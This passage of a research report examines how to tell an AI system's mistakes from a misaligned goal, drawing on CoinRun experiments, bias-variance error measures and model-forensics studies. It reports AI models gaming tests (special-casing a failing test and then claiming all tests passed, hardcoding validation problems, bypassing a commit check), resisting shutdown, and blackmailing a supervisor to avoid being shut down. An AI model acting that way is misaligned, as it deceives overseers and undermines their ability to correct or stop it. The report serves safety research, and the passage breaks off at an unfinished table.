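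If the agent wanted the coin but believed it was always farther to the right, it must have kept that belief even after running past a coin in plain view. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and describe a level where it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

The agent may have failed to register a coin that was on the screen. Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the training of the component that chooses actions. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This result is consistent both with a system that doesn't register coins and with one that registers them but attaches no value to them.

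Still, the mistake explanation now requires assuming that the agent wants coins but never acts on that desire, and that it always fails to notice them. The claim that the agent's goal is to move right predicts the same behavior with fewer assumptions. To support the mistake explanation, someone would have to find a situation in which the desire for coins changes what the agent does.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for such an effect in 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 percent. They plausibly attribute the difference to the agent's skill in avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. A weak attraction to coins would also raise the figure, but the agent at the wall showed no sign of one. A different goal therefore explains this agent better, provided that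 "goal" doesn't imply much sophistication. Even then, the system had no single target, because the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, while the component that chose the actions kept the agent running through it.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the two explanations are harder to separate. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. We could conclude that it wanted yellow things, or that it wanted the kind of object it had been rewarded for reaching and took the gem to be one. In training, the yellow thing and the line were always the same object, so the reward didn't determine which choice would be a mistake. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

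One agent seems to have both had a different goal and made a mistake. It was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and it earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up one key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which suggests that it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen. This was a mistake even if its goal was to collect as many keys as possible, because the pictures only showed the keys it already held.

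Armstrong and colleagues then trained an agent that does go back for the coin. The agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. Their proprietary program compared what the agent saw in those levels with the training levels and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. A version that used the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

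This doesn't show whether the original agent could recognize coins, because the new agent had extra training. But it does show that the rewards in the original training levels fit both goals equally well. It is also unclear whether the original agent counts as misaligned under the Codex definition, because nothing it encountered indicated that anyone wanted the coin rather than the end of the level.

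The new agent also did well in a level where the original agent stayed at the left, apparently unable to get past some monsters. The new agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level. What looks like a lack of ability may have depended on the original agent's goal, since only an agent heading for the right end had to get past the monsters.

### What the system knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is when a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences that the developer did not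 intend. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.

Some AI researchers distinguish mistakes from misalignment because the remedies differ. They recommend reducing harm from mistakes by making the system more capable, keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically for safety, and releasing it in stages. To address misalignment, they try to train the system to have the right goals, and they monitor it and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted insider in case that training fails. They expect mistakes to be much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan. If someone wrongly classified a misaligned system's action as a mistake, the system might therefore not get the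 safeguards these researchers think it needs.

If the backup agent wrongly believed that a second copy existed, it made a mistake like the one on the power grid. If it expected to lose the only backups and valued space more than keeping them, it was misaligned. The case is harder to classify if the agent failed to make an inference. It knew what both files said, but whether it knew that the deletion would destroy the backups depends on the theory of belief. If an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, it did know, and was misaligned. If its beliefs were fragmented, or it never carried out the step that would have combined them, it made a mistake.

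Shah and colleagues say that their short definition uses a very broad notion of knowing. It includes cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias or where training has taught it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. This makes sense for a safety plan, because a system with a harmful bias can be dangerous without thinking about the harm. But suppose the backup agent trained on servers where links never mattered and came to ignore them. We could call this an instinctive bias against checking links, which might count as misalignment, or a check it never learned to make, which would be a mistake.

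Even with a narrower definition of knowing, an interpreter has to work out what the agent believed before she can apply the criterion, and she can't do that from the deletion alone. If she infers that the agent must have known because it went ahead, she has already assumed that it had a different goal.

She could ask the agent. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that models which had exploited flaws in the scoring of their tasks recognized, when asked, that users would not want this. So the models had some grasp of what users wanted, and it would be hard to blame their behavior on an inability to tell. This is better evidence for the second ability in the Codex definition than OpenAI's assumption about further training is.

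But what models say when asked about users' wishes isn't enough to show that they exploited the flaws knowingly. The question can make a model use information it wasn't using before, just as asking Jack about Beatrice Ogden brought back her apartment number. A model that answers afterwards may also have its finished work in view, which makes the problem easier to recognize. If exploiting the flaw took several steps designed around the way the scoring worked, the model was probably using information about the scoring. That doesn't show whether it was also using information about what the user would object to.

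The backup agent's answer would be even less informative. If the company asked, "Would we have wanted folder 7 deleted?", an agent that had overlooked the link could now see its mistake and say no. An agent that put saving space first could also say no, because it may know what the company wants.

Siu and colleagues offer a way to classify actions without judging what the agent knows. In one of their examples, which is close to the backup case, a coding agent assigned to fix a storage overflow deletes a production database. The agent is still pursuing its authorized task, but the deletion goes beyond what the task authorized. A security system that could trace the link between action and task could block the deletion of folder 7 on the same grounds, whatever the agent believed or wanted. That would protect the backups, but the company would still not know what needed fixing, because a careless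 agent and one that puts freeing space first would both have exceeded their authority in the same way.

### Whether the errors repeat

A single deletion may be a fluke, so it helps to see what the agent does over many attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" and acting in ways that don't serve any goal. They use a standard result from statistics to divide a model's errors into two parts:

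error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors vary but average out to zero.

Bias and variance are easy to calculate with Brier error, one of the measures researchers use. Suppose a question has two options and A is correct. We write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other, then add up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. If the model always chooses B, its average answer is 0 for A and 1 for B, so bias² is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. The variance is 0 because the model's answers never change, so the error-incoherence is also 0.

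If the model chooses A or B at random, its average answer is one half for each option, so bias² is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Each answer differs from that average by one half on both options, so the variance is also 0.5. Variance therefore accounts for half of the error, which makes the error-incoherence 0.5.

#### What Hägele and colleagues found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The tasks included difficult science and general knowledge questions, questions about the models' own attitudes to things like accepting changes to their training objectives, and repairs to real software that automatic tests could check. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and made three attempts with each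 set, so the variation came from the prompts as well as from random sampling.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or with the number of actions in the software tasks. Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, so this might only have meant that models are less consistent on hard questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget made them more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

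The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy general knowledge questions were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

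Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions coherently. This experiment comes closest to separating a goal from the ability to pursue it. But they measured variance between runs from different starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same one. A consistent error in calculating the steps would also have counted as bias.

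Some researchers predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will tend to be inconsistent and won't reflect the pursuit of any stable goal.

#### Is bias a wrong goal?

Their prediction assumes that failures dominated by bias correspond to "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". The backup example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the company runs the agent many times on fresh copies of the server and treats leaving folder 7 alone as the correct answer.

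| Agent | How often it deletes folder 7 | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep the backups but never checks links | Always | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks space above backups | Always | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants to keep the backups but checks links only half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Values space and backups about equally, so sampling decides | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

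The first two agents have the same score although only one has a different goal, and the same is true of the last two. If an agent deletes the folder with probability *q*, bias² is 2*q*² and variance is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which add up to 2*q*. Dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *q*. For a single question with two possible answers, error-incoherence is therefore just the proportion of correct answers, and gives no information about why the others are wrong.

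The measure is more useful for a set of questions. Suppose an agent should leave ten folders alone. One agent always deletes the same folder and spares the other nine, while another deletes each of the ten in one run out of ten. Both average one error in ten decisions, but the error-incoherence is 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second. In the first case, the company should look for something special about that folder. In the second, taking a majority vote over several independent runs would prevent most of the losses. Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions over several attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

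Some of the rise in error-incoherence on the hardest questions may simply come from larger models starting to get them right. By the same arithmetic, if a model improves from always failing a hard question to failing it half the time, its error-incoherence on that question rises from 0 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues note that a model can have a lower error rate and higher error-incoherence.

High variance doesn't rule out a different goal either. Suppose the server has three folders that contain backups, and an agent whose only goal is to free space deletes one of them at random in each run. The correct choice is to leave all three alone, so the agent is wrong every time. On average, it picks the correct option 0 times per run and each of the other three 1/3 of the time. Bias² is then 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3, and the total error is 2, so error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from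 variance, is 1/3. The agent pursued the same goal in every run, but its choices varied because that goal didn't depend on which folder it deleted.

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the designers intended. This helps identify a badly chosen training objective, but it doesn't separate a mistake from a different goal. Suppose the training objective correctly rewarded keeping backups. An agent that never learned to check links would deviate from it on average, and so would one that learned to value empty disks.

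In the science questions, bias is usually easier to explain without a wrong goal. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times, it probably has a false belief or keeps repeating a faulty step. The answer key could also be wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that it has no errors, so a model that consistently gave the right answer to a mislabeled question would be scored as consistently wrong.

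For similar reasons, a low share of bias on these questions is only weak evidence that models lack unintended goals. On most of the questions, a model has little to gain from a wrong answer, so a goal that conflicted with the user's might not affect the results. The backup agent, for example, could answer chemistry questions consistently and still rank storage space above backups. The questions about the models' attitudes are more relevant, although a model's answers about what it would do may differ from what it does.

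### Having an ability and using it

These criteria are especially hard to apply when a system has an ability but doesn't use it. Suppose the agent traces the link and spares folder 7 in 49 of 50 runs, but deletes it in the other. The agent evidently could do what the company wanted, so the deletion isn't strictly a capability failure, but it doesn't have to come from a misaligned goal either. Similarly, a pianist who misses a note in a piece she has played well for years was able to play it and didn't mean to miss it.

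OpenAI's researchers wrote that a fully aligned model would "always write the best code it was capable of". By that standard, every lapse by an able system is a sign of misalignment. Neither humans nor Cherniak's minimally rational agents would meet it. Lapses are more informative when a goal would explain their pattern better than an error would, for example if the agent fails to trace links only when tracing them would leave it with less space.

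General capability is also a poor guide to whether an agent will make a particular inference. An agent may write excellent software and still plan deletions from a list of folder sizes without looking up links. A much weaker agent might look them up every time because its instructions include a checklist with that step. Making the first agent more capable might improve its software without changing how it plans deletions.

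The company would therefore learn less than it might expect from asking the agent what else will disappear with folder 7, because nobody asked the agent that when it deleted the folder. To find out how often the agent traces links in its ordinary work, the company would have to give it the same list of sizes and the same instructions to free space, without asking about links.

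## Which experiments tell a mistaken model from one with another goal?

The company could watch the agent work from its usual list and instructions to learn how often it traces links, but not why it sometimes doesn't. To find out why, the company has to change something about the situation and check whether the behavior changes as one explanation predicts. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda developed this idea into a procedure for investigating language models. They have since called it model forensics, and stress that an investigation can clear a model as well as incriminate it.

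They separate misalignment from mistakes much as Shah and colleagues do, by what the system knew. Their companion essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, describes a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. Blocking destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough if the model was only trying to make the program faster, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the block.

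Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, and list the explanations that the text suggests. They then test those explanations with environment interventions, controlled changes to the model's prompt or surroundings. Singh and colleagues practiced this procedure on six simulated tasks in which models behaved in worrying ways.

Investigators don't treat the chain of thought as proof, because it does not always reflect what drives a model's behavior. Its main use is to suggest explanations they would not have thought of. For example, when Anthropic planted fake defamatory material about itself in web search results, its model Claude Opus 4.5 made up other results. Anthropic found that this apparent deception occurred because the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, and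 had been trained to ignore such attacks. An investigator who considered only whether the model was confused or protecting Anthropic would probably have missed this explanation.

Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, Singh and colleagues look for agreement between independent experiments. Suppose the company considers a mistake and a different goal equally likely, then gets a test result that is three times as likely if the agent made a mistake as if it had a different goal. The probability of a mistake rises to 75 percent. A second result of the same strength raises it to 90 percent, but only if the two tests can't both go wrong for the same reason. If both tests rely on the agent not suspecting that it is being tested, and it does suspect this, the second result adds almost nothing.

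### Kimi's shortcuts

The researchers' investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how the steps fit together. They asked Kimi to add an automatic check to a software library. Whenever someone committed new work (saved it to the project's history), a type checker would look for code that handles the wrong kind of data. Kimi also had to create and commit a small marker file. But the library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could fix all the errors first, or violate its instructions and get the commit through without fixing them. It used a workaround in 13 percent of runs.

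Kimi's chain of thought often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and Kimi sometimes claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's. These remarks suggest that Kimi wanted to avoid the effort, but it may instead have misunderstood the task and believed it should leave the old errors alone.

The researchers tested the first explanation by reducing the number of errors. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and its rate of workarounds did fall smoothly. Let *v* be the value to the model of following the instructions, *c* the value of avoiding the effort of fixing one error, and *n* the number of errors. A workaround is the better option when *nc* is greater than *v*, so the incentive to use one weakens as *n* falls. Random sampling would turn this sharp threshold into a gradual decline.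 A model that believed old errors were not its responsibility would have no reason to change its behavior as *n* fell.

A large number of errors might itself lead Kimi to believe that it should leave them alone, since a user who asks for a small change may not expect hundreds of repairs. The researchers' second test addresses this possibility by describing the situation in the third person and asking Kimi what should happen. If Kimi had believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should have said so at least some of the time, but it never did.

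This is good evidence against a lasting false belief about the task. It is weaker evidence against an inferential failure, because the question may have reminded Kimi of something it was not using while it worked, and a model may judge its own shortcuts more leniently than another's. More errors also make a job longer, so Kimi could have lost track of its instructions. A version with just as many errors, but a single command that repaired them all, would help test this because it would greatly reduce the effort without reducing the number of errors Kimi has to read about. Still, the two results and the remarks in the chain of thought all point toward effort avoidance, and anyone who attributed the behavior to forgetting would have to explain each of them separately.

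#### Did Kimi know that the user would object?

Singh and colleagues then asked whether Kimi took its shortcuts knowing that the developer would disapprove. They reasoned that a model that knew this should try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would find the workaround. Kimi might prefer narrow reviews for innocent reasons, so the researchers compared its choices after workarounds with its choices after it had properly fixed all the errors. It did not choose the narrow review more often after a workaround.

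They concluded that Kimi's laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They called this only an absence of evidence. Kimi may have recognized the test, or may not have understood how the choice of scope affected what reviewers would see. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover up its work.

The verdict makes sense once we separate a model's goals from its beliefs about what its user will accept. An employee who cuts corners because she dislikes tedious work, and assumes her manager won't mind, ranks her aims differently from her manager and also has a false belief about him. By this report's definitions, Kimi's effort avoidance is a different goal, even if Kimi never meant to defy anyone. The experiment with fewer errors suggests that the behavior didn't come from a misunderstanding that clearer documentation would fix, though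 a developer who hears only that there was "no evidence of misalignment" might conclude that it did.

Some of the evidence also counts against the idea that Kimi thought the user wouldn't mind. Whenever the researchers asked in the third person, Kimi answered that the errors needed fixing. It also called its approach more proper than the user's, so it seems to have noticed that the two differed. This doesn't prove that Kimi was aware, when it took the shortcut, that the user would probably disapprove, but it remains possible.

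A lack of concealment is particularly weak evidence of ignorance, as later experiments with other models show. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models had to write programs to a specification, but one of the automatic tests contradicted it. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts by rewriting its solution so that the contradictory test passed. In 70 of the 83, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. So in those 70 attempts it knew it was breaking the specification and told the people who could object. The review-scope test would not have flagged a model like this.

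Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts and never explained the conflict. In one task, searching a sorted list, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the contradictory test, and kept a correct algorithm for every other input. It then reported that all the tests passed. Gemini very likely knew how to search a list, since the rest of its code did so correctly. It also singled out the one exceptional case, which suggests that it was using information about the conflict. But it may have thought that the user mostly cared about passing the tests, and we can't tell from its silence whether it did.

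In an earlier part of the study, which presented 200 written dilemmas, Kimi had never chosen a shortcut and Gemini had chosen one only twice. A model's answers about hypothetical cases, including answers in the third person, therefore need checking against what it does in real ones.

### Reminder or deterrent?

In another experiment, the team gave Kimi K2 Thinking a variant of a task designed by METR. Kimi had to improve the prompt with which GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, solved math problems in general, and it could measure its progress on a validation set of problems. It often hardcoded this set, building those particular problems into its solution instead of finding a method that would work on others. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of hardcoding. They attributed the original behavior to poor judgment rather than reward hacking,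 which is the deliberate exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored.

This could well be right. Kimi may have wanted to improve GPT-3.5's math in general but, while trying to raise the score, never considered whether its changes would help with new problems. Cherniak's account of Smith and the gasoline tank predicts this kind of recovery, because the question brings the task's purpose and the current plan to mind at the same time.

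But the same requirement could have stopped a model that was hardcoding deliberately. Having to report on hardcoding after every turn suggests that somebody disapproves of it and may read the reports. A model that wanted a high score would then have to stop hardcoding, admit to it or lie about it. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, we can represent the change either as an improved planner with the same reward function or as the same planner responding to a situation in which hardcoding earns less reward.

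A third possibility is that Kimi thought hardcoding was an acceptable way to do the job, and learned from the requirement that it wasn't. In that case, Kimi had a false belief about what the user wanted, and the researchers corrected it by accident.

A further experiment could separate reminding from deterring by changing one at a time.

| Change to the task | Kimi had overlooked the problem | Kimi knew and feared discovery |
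|---|---|---|
| It must check for hardcoding in notes that nobody will read | Stops | Continues |
| It learns that people will review its work, but nobody mentions hardcoding | Mostly continues | Stops |

The experiment would be imperfect because Kimi may not believe that its notes are private, and because the prospect of a review can make a model more careful in its work as well as more cautious about being caught. Still, if the private check alone stopped the hardcoding, fear of discovery would become a much less likely explanation. The check would also tell Kimi that hardcoding is a concern, so the experimenters would need another version to test whether that information mattered. That version could ask Kimi to note how its prompt would do on problems it hasn't seen, without suggesting that anything is wrong.

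The same researchers found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously on puzzles and was very hard to stop with prompts. When they made it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. So it could evidently play without cheating, and a lack of instructions doesn't seem to have been the problem. Perhaps it assumes that trying anything is harmless when it works on a puzzle alone, but takes the rules seriously when its cheating would disadvantage a person. However, a human opponent is also observing the model, so this experiment leaves open the same question as the written reports.

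### Why did models resist shutdown?

The best-known dispute about such experiments concerns models that keep working when they should let someone shut them down. It began with Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes Palisade's experiments, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a series of simple math problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The experimenters counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

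*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A user instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but only 2 percent of the time when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

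Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed an explicit instruction not to interfere with shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite the instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that these results had a simpler explanation than models wanting to stay in operation. They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its next step was to ask for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times.

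| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Complied |
|---|---|
| The next request would shut it down | 7% |
| Also, in advance, that this might happen and it should allow it | 84% |
| Also that allowing shutdown came before all other instructions, and that it should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| Also that its developers would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |

When Gemini resisted shutdown, its chain of thought referred to completing the main task, or at least saving its progress. The reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. This happened in a third of the failures in the first version and in 89 percent of the much rarer failures in the second. In another control experiment, the shutdown request came only after Gemini had submitted its answers, and it complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials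 of each clarified version and of this control. The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive.

The last row of the table and the control experiment are the best evidence against self-preservation. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and should also have resisted after finishing the math. The model could have suspected that the threat wasn't real, so a weak preference for survival remains possible. The DeepMind team accept this, and say only that their environment is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

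One of Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a general survival motive. They thought much of it came from something like a drive to complete the task, as the title of their paper suggests, and the two groups largely agree on this. The researcher also pointed out that giving the shutdown instruction precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. And you can nearly always find some prompt that removes a particular behavior, so finding one doesn't explain the behavior.

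#### A drive to finish is also a goal

This reply matters because ruling out self-preservation, one of three possible explanations, leaves two others. A model may have been unsure which of its two instructions the user cared about more, or it may have understood that it was supposed to stop but given more weight to finishing the problems.

| Experiment | Wants to survive | Wants above all to finish | Unsure of the user's priorities |
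|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| The model faces replacement | Resists more | No change | No change |
| The instructions clearly put shutdown first | May resist | May resist | Complies |

Only the last row can separate the two remaining explanations, and only if the model still resists after a clear instruction, in which case it probably wasn't just unsure. If it complies, it may have been unsure before, or it may have had a drive to finish that was weaker than its disposition to obey emphatic instructions. Suppose a model gives finishing a weight of *f* and obeying the shutdown instruction a weight of *s*. It resists whenever *f* is greater than *s*, and a stronger instruction can raise *s* above *f* without correcting any misunderstanding.

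Grok 4 seems to fit this pattern. It still resisted shutdown about two thirds of the time when told to allow it even at the expense of the task, an instruction that leaves little doubt about what the user wants. More emphatic wording made it resist less, though the wording added more force than information. Confusion could still explain the resistance if Grok 4 took the whole exercise for a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes did, because a clear statement of priorities might not correct that false belief. Reading Grok 4's reasoning at the point where it decided would be a sensible way to look for such a belief.

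For Gemini 2.5 Pro, confusion is more plausible, partly because the researchers found a specific misunderstanding. Gemini sometimes produced no command, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The researchers' clarified instructions therefore explained both how to comply and which instruction took priority. Gemini's behavior improved, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each part. Even here, one critic of the DeepMind team's conclusion preferred the explanation that the models saw how avoiding shutdown would help them but didn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction.

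Thorstad takes the two sets of results as a reason for caution about claims that models will resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He notes that most of the lasting trouble came from Grok 4. His point is fair about how widespread the problem was in these trials, but it doesn't show that the other models were confused to begin with.

Experiments also need to distinguish a model's own goal from one given in its instructions. The user had told these models to solve math problems, so training didn't need to give them a special desire to do so. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that in deception experiments, too, an objective in the model's instructions can fully explain its behavior. None of the designs tested there could show that the objective was the model's own. Similarly, resistance to shutdown during an assigned task shows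 that a model may pursue the task too hard. To show that the model has a drive to finish tasks that persists across situations, experimenters would need to find the same pattern when nobody had asked it to finish anything.

### What lowered the blackmail rate?

In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown, which again suggested self-preservation.

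One apparently harmless sentence in this scenario's prompt told the model to analyze its situation and consider what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed this sentence, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 percent to 18 percent.

It is less clear what the sentence did. It may have been a hint about the role the experimenters wanted the model to play. It may have made continued operation seem more important. Or it may have led the model to infer, as it otherwise would not have, that the planned shutdown would end whatever it was working on. In this last case, the 18 percent is no more reassuring than the 86 percent. The model's goals would be the same in both versions, and the supervisor would have been safer with the shorter prompt only because the model didn't think its situation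 through. Inferential failures can therefore prevent harm as well as cause it, because a model with a harmful goal may fail to draw the conclusion that would lead it to act.

A model's chain of thought doesn't settle which explanation is right. Macar and colleagues examined the sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning and found that they had a negligible effect on how often the models went on to blackmail. Investigators can measure this effect by resampling, which means going back to some point in the reasoning, letting the model continue many times, and comparing how often the behavior follows. If sentences about survival hardly change the rate, they may accompany the decision without causing it.

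A single rate also hides how a model avoids doing harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, divide each model response into three classes. The model takes the harmful action, refuses it and accepts the loss of its goal, or does neither. This gives a simple identity:

harmful-action rate = share of responses that resolve the conflict × share of those that are harmful.

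A harm rate of 18 percent could mean that a model resolves the conflict 90 percent of the time and chooses harm in 20 percent of those cases (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). It could also mean that the model resolves the conflict only 20 percent of the time and chooses harm in 90 percent of those cases. The first model usually refuses, but the second rarely resolves the conflict at all, and a more capable successor that resolved it more often might be much more dangerous.

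Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When it had to use tools to work through a simulated mailbox, its low rate of harmful action came mostly from runs that never reached a resolution, and less from refusals. The rate of harmful action fell as the model had to discover more for itself. Nobody knows whether the same explanation applies to Claude Opus 4.1's 18 percent, but researchers could look for it by counting unresolved runs and refusals separately.

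Their other main experiment tests for goals more directly. They asked Qwen to compare pairs of goals, judging which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms, judging which was more severe. From the answers they gave every goal a score for importance and every harm a score for severity. They then told the model outright that it could save a certain goal only by doing a certain harm, and measured how strongly it leaned toward each option. A model for predicting these choices has the form

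leaning toward harm = *a* + *b* × importance of the goal + *c* × severity of the harm,

where *c* is negative because severe harms push the model toward refusal. The two scores together explained more than half of the variation in cases that the researchers had held back. Since the prompt stated every relevant fact, a failure to connect facts can't explain why Qwen accepted more harm for the sake of more important goals. It seems to have weighed one against the other. The result resembles the effect of the number of errors on Kimi's shortcuts: a behavior that rises and falls with what the model stands to gain looks more like a choice than a slip.

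*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea more broadly. It estimates how twelve features of the environment, six strategic and six not, affect unsanctioned behavior by language models. If a system is pursuing a goal its users wouldn't approve of, a feature such as the amount of oversight should affect its behavior more than a feature with no bearing on success. Such estimates are useful when single runs are too unclear to interpret, which Singh and colleagues think is the case for models that aim only for the appearance of success.

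### Checking the tests

An intervention shows what causes a behavior only if it changes what the experimenter meant to change. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists three ways this can fail. The change may be incomplete, as when someone deletes a deadline from the prompt but leaves it in a file that the model reads. It may have side effects, like the requirement that reminded Kimi about hardcoding and perhaps also warned it. Or two causes may interact. Suppose the backup agent overlooks links when it plans from a list of sizes, and also whenever it is short of time. Replacing the list or giving the agent more time would leave the other cause in place, so someone who tried each change separately would see no effect and conclude that neither mattered.

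A model that recognizes a test can also spoil the result by behaving well during the test. Anthropic's researchers, who audit models in simulated deployments, chose their main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention an evaluation. They add that this selection is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

The review-scope test found no concealment by Kimi, but we don't know whether it would have detected a model that did conceal things. The researchers could check this with a positive control, giving the same choice to a model they had trained or instructed to hide its shortcuts. If that model chose narrow reviews, the fact that Kimi didn't would be much stronger evidence that Kimi wasn't concealing anything.

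Singh and colleagues have proposed a control that fits this question even better. In it, two models take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake, and an investigation succeeds if its report incriminates only the first. They tried a rough version with a task in which a model has to pay back a friend. One model had secret instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by a single letter. The other did the honest task, and the researchers then altered its record so that the misspelled address replaced the correct one everywhere. Both records ended with money going to the wrong address, but the researchers knew the cause in each case. They describe the setup as hacky, and a false address is simpler to arrange than a missed inference. A similar control for the backup case would need one model that has both facts but reliably fails to combine them, and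 another that combines them and takes the bad action anyway.

A plain warning about folder 7 tells the agent what the deletion would do, but also hints that it shouldn't go ahead. The company could also run trials that separate these effects. In one, it could list what deleting each folder on the server would remove, all in the same neutral style, so that the line about the backups gets no special emphasis. In another, it could tell the agent that the backups matter more than any amount of space, without mentioning what is linked to what.

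If the agent keeps the folder after reading the neutral list, it had probably missed the consequence. If it reads the list and deletes the folder anyway, but keeps it after the statement about priorities, the original deletion looks more like a result of what it valued. The agent was evidently able to work out the consequence, since it must have done so for itself in the second trial. Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a statement about priorities may lead an agent to check its work more carefully, and a long list of consequences may suggest that somebody is worried about them.

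### What each test can and cannot separate

| Test | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
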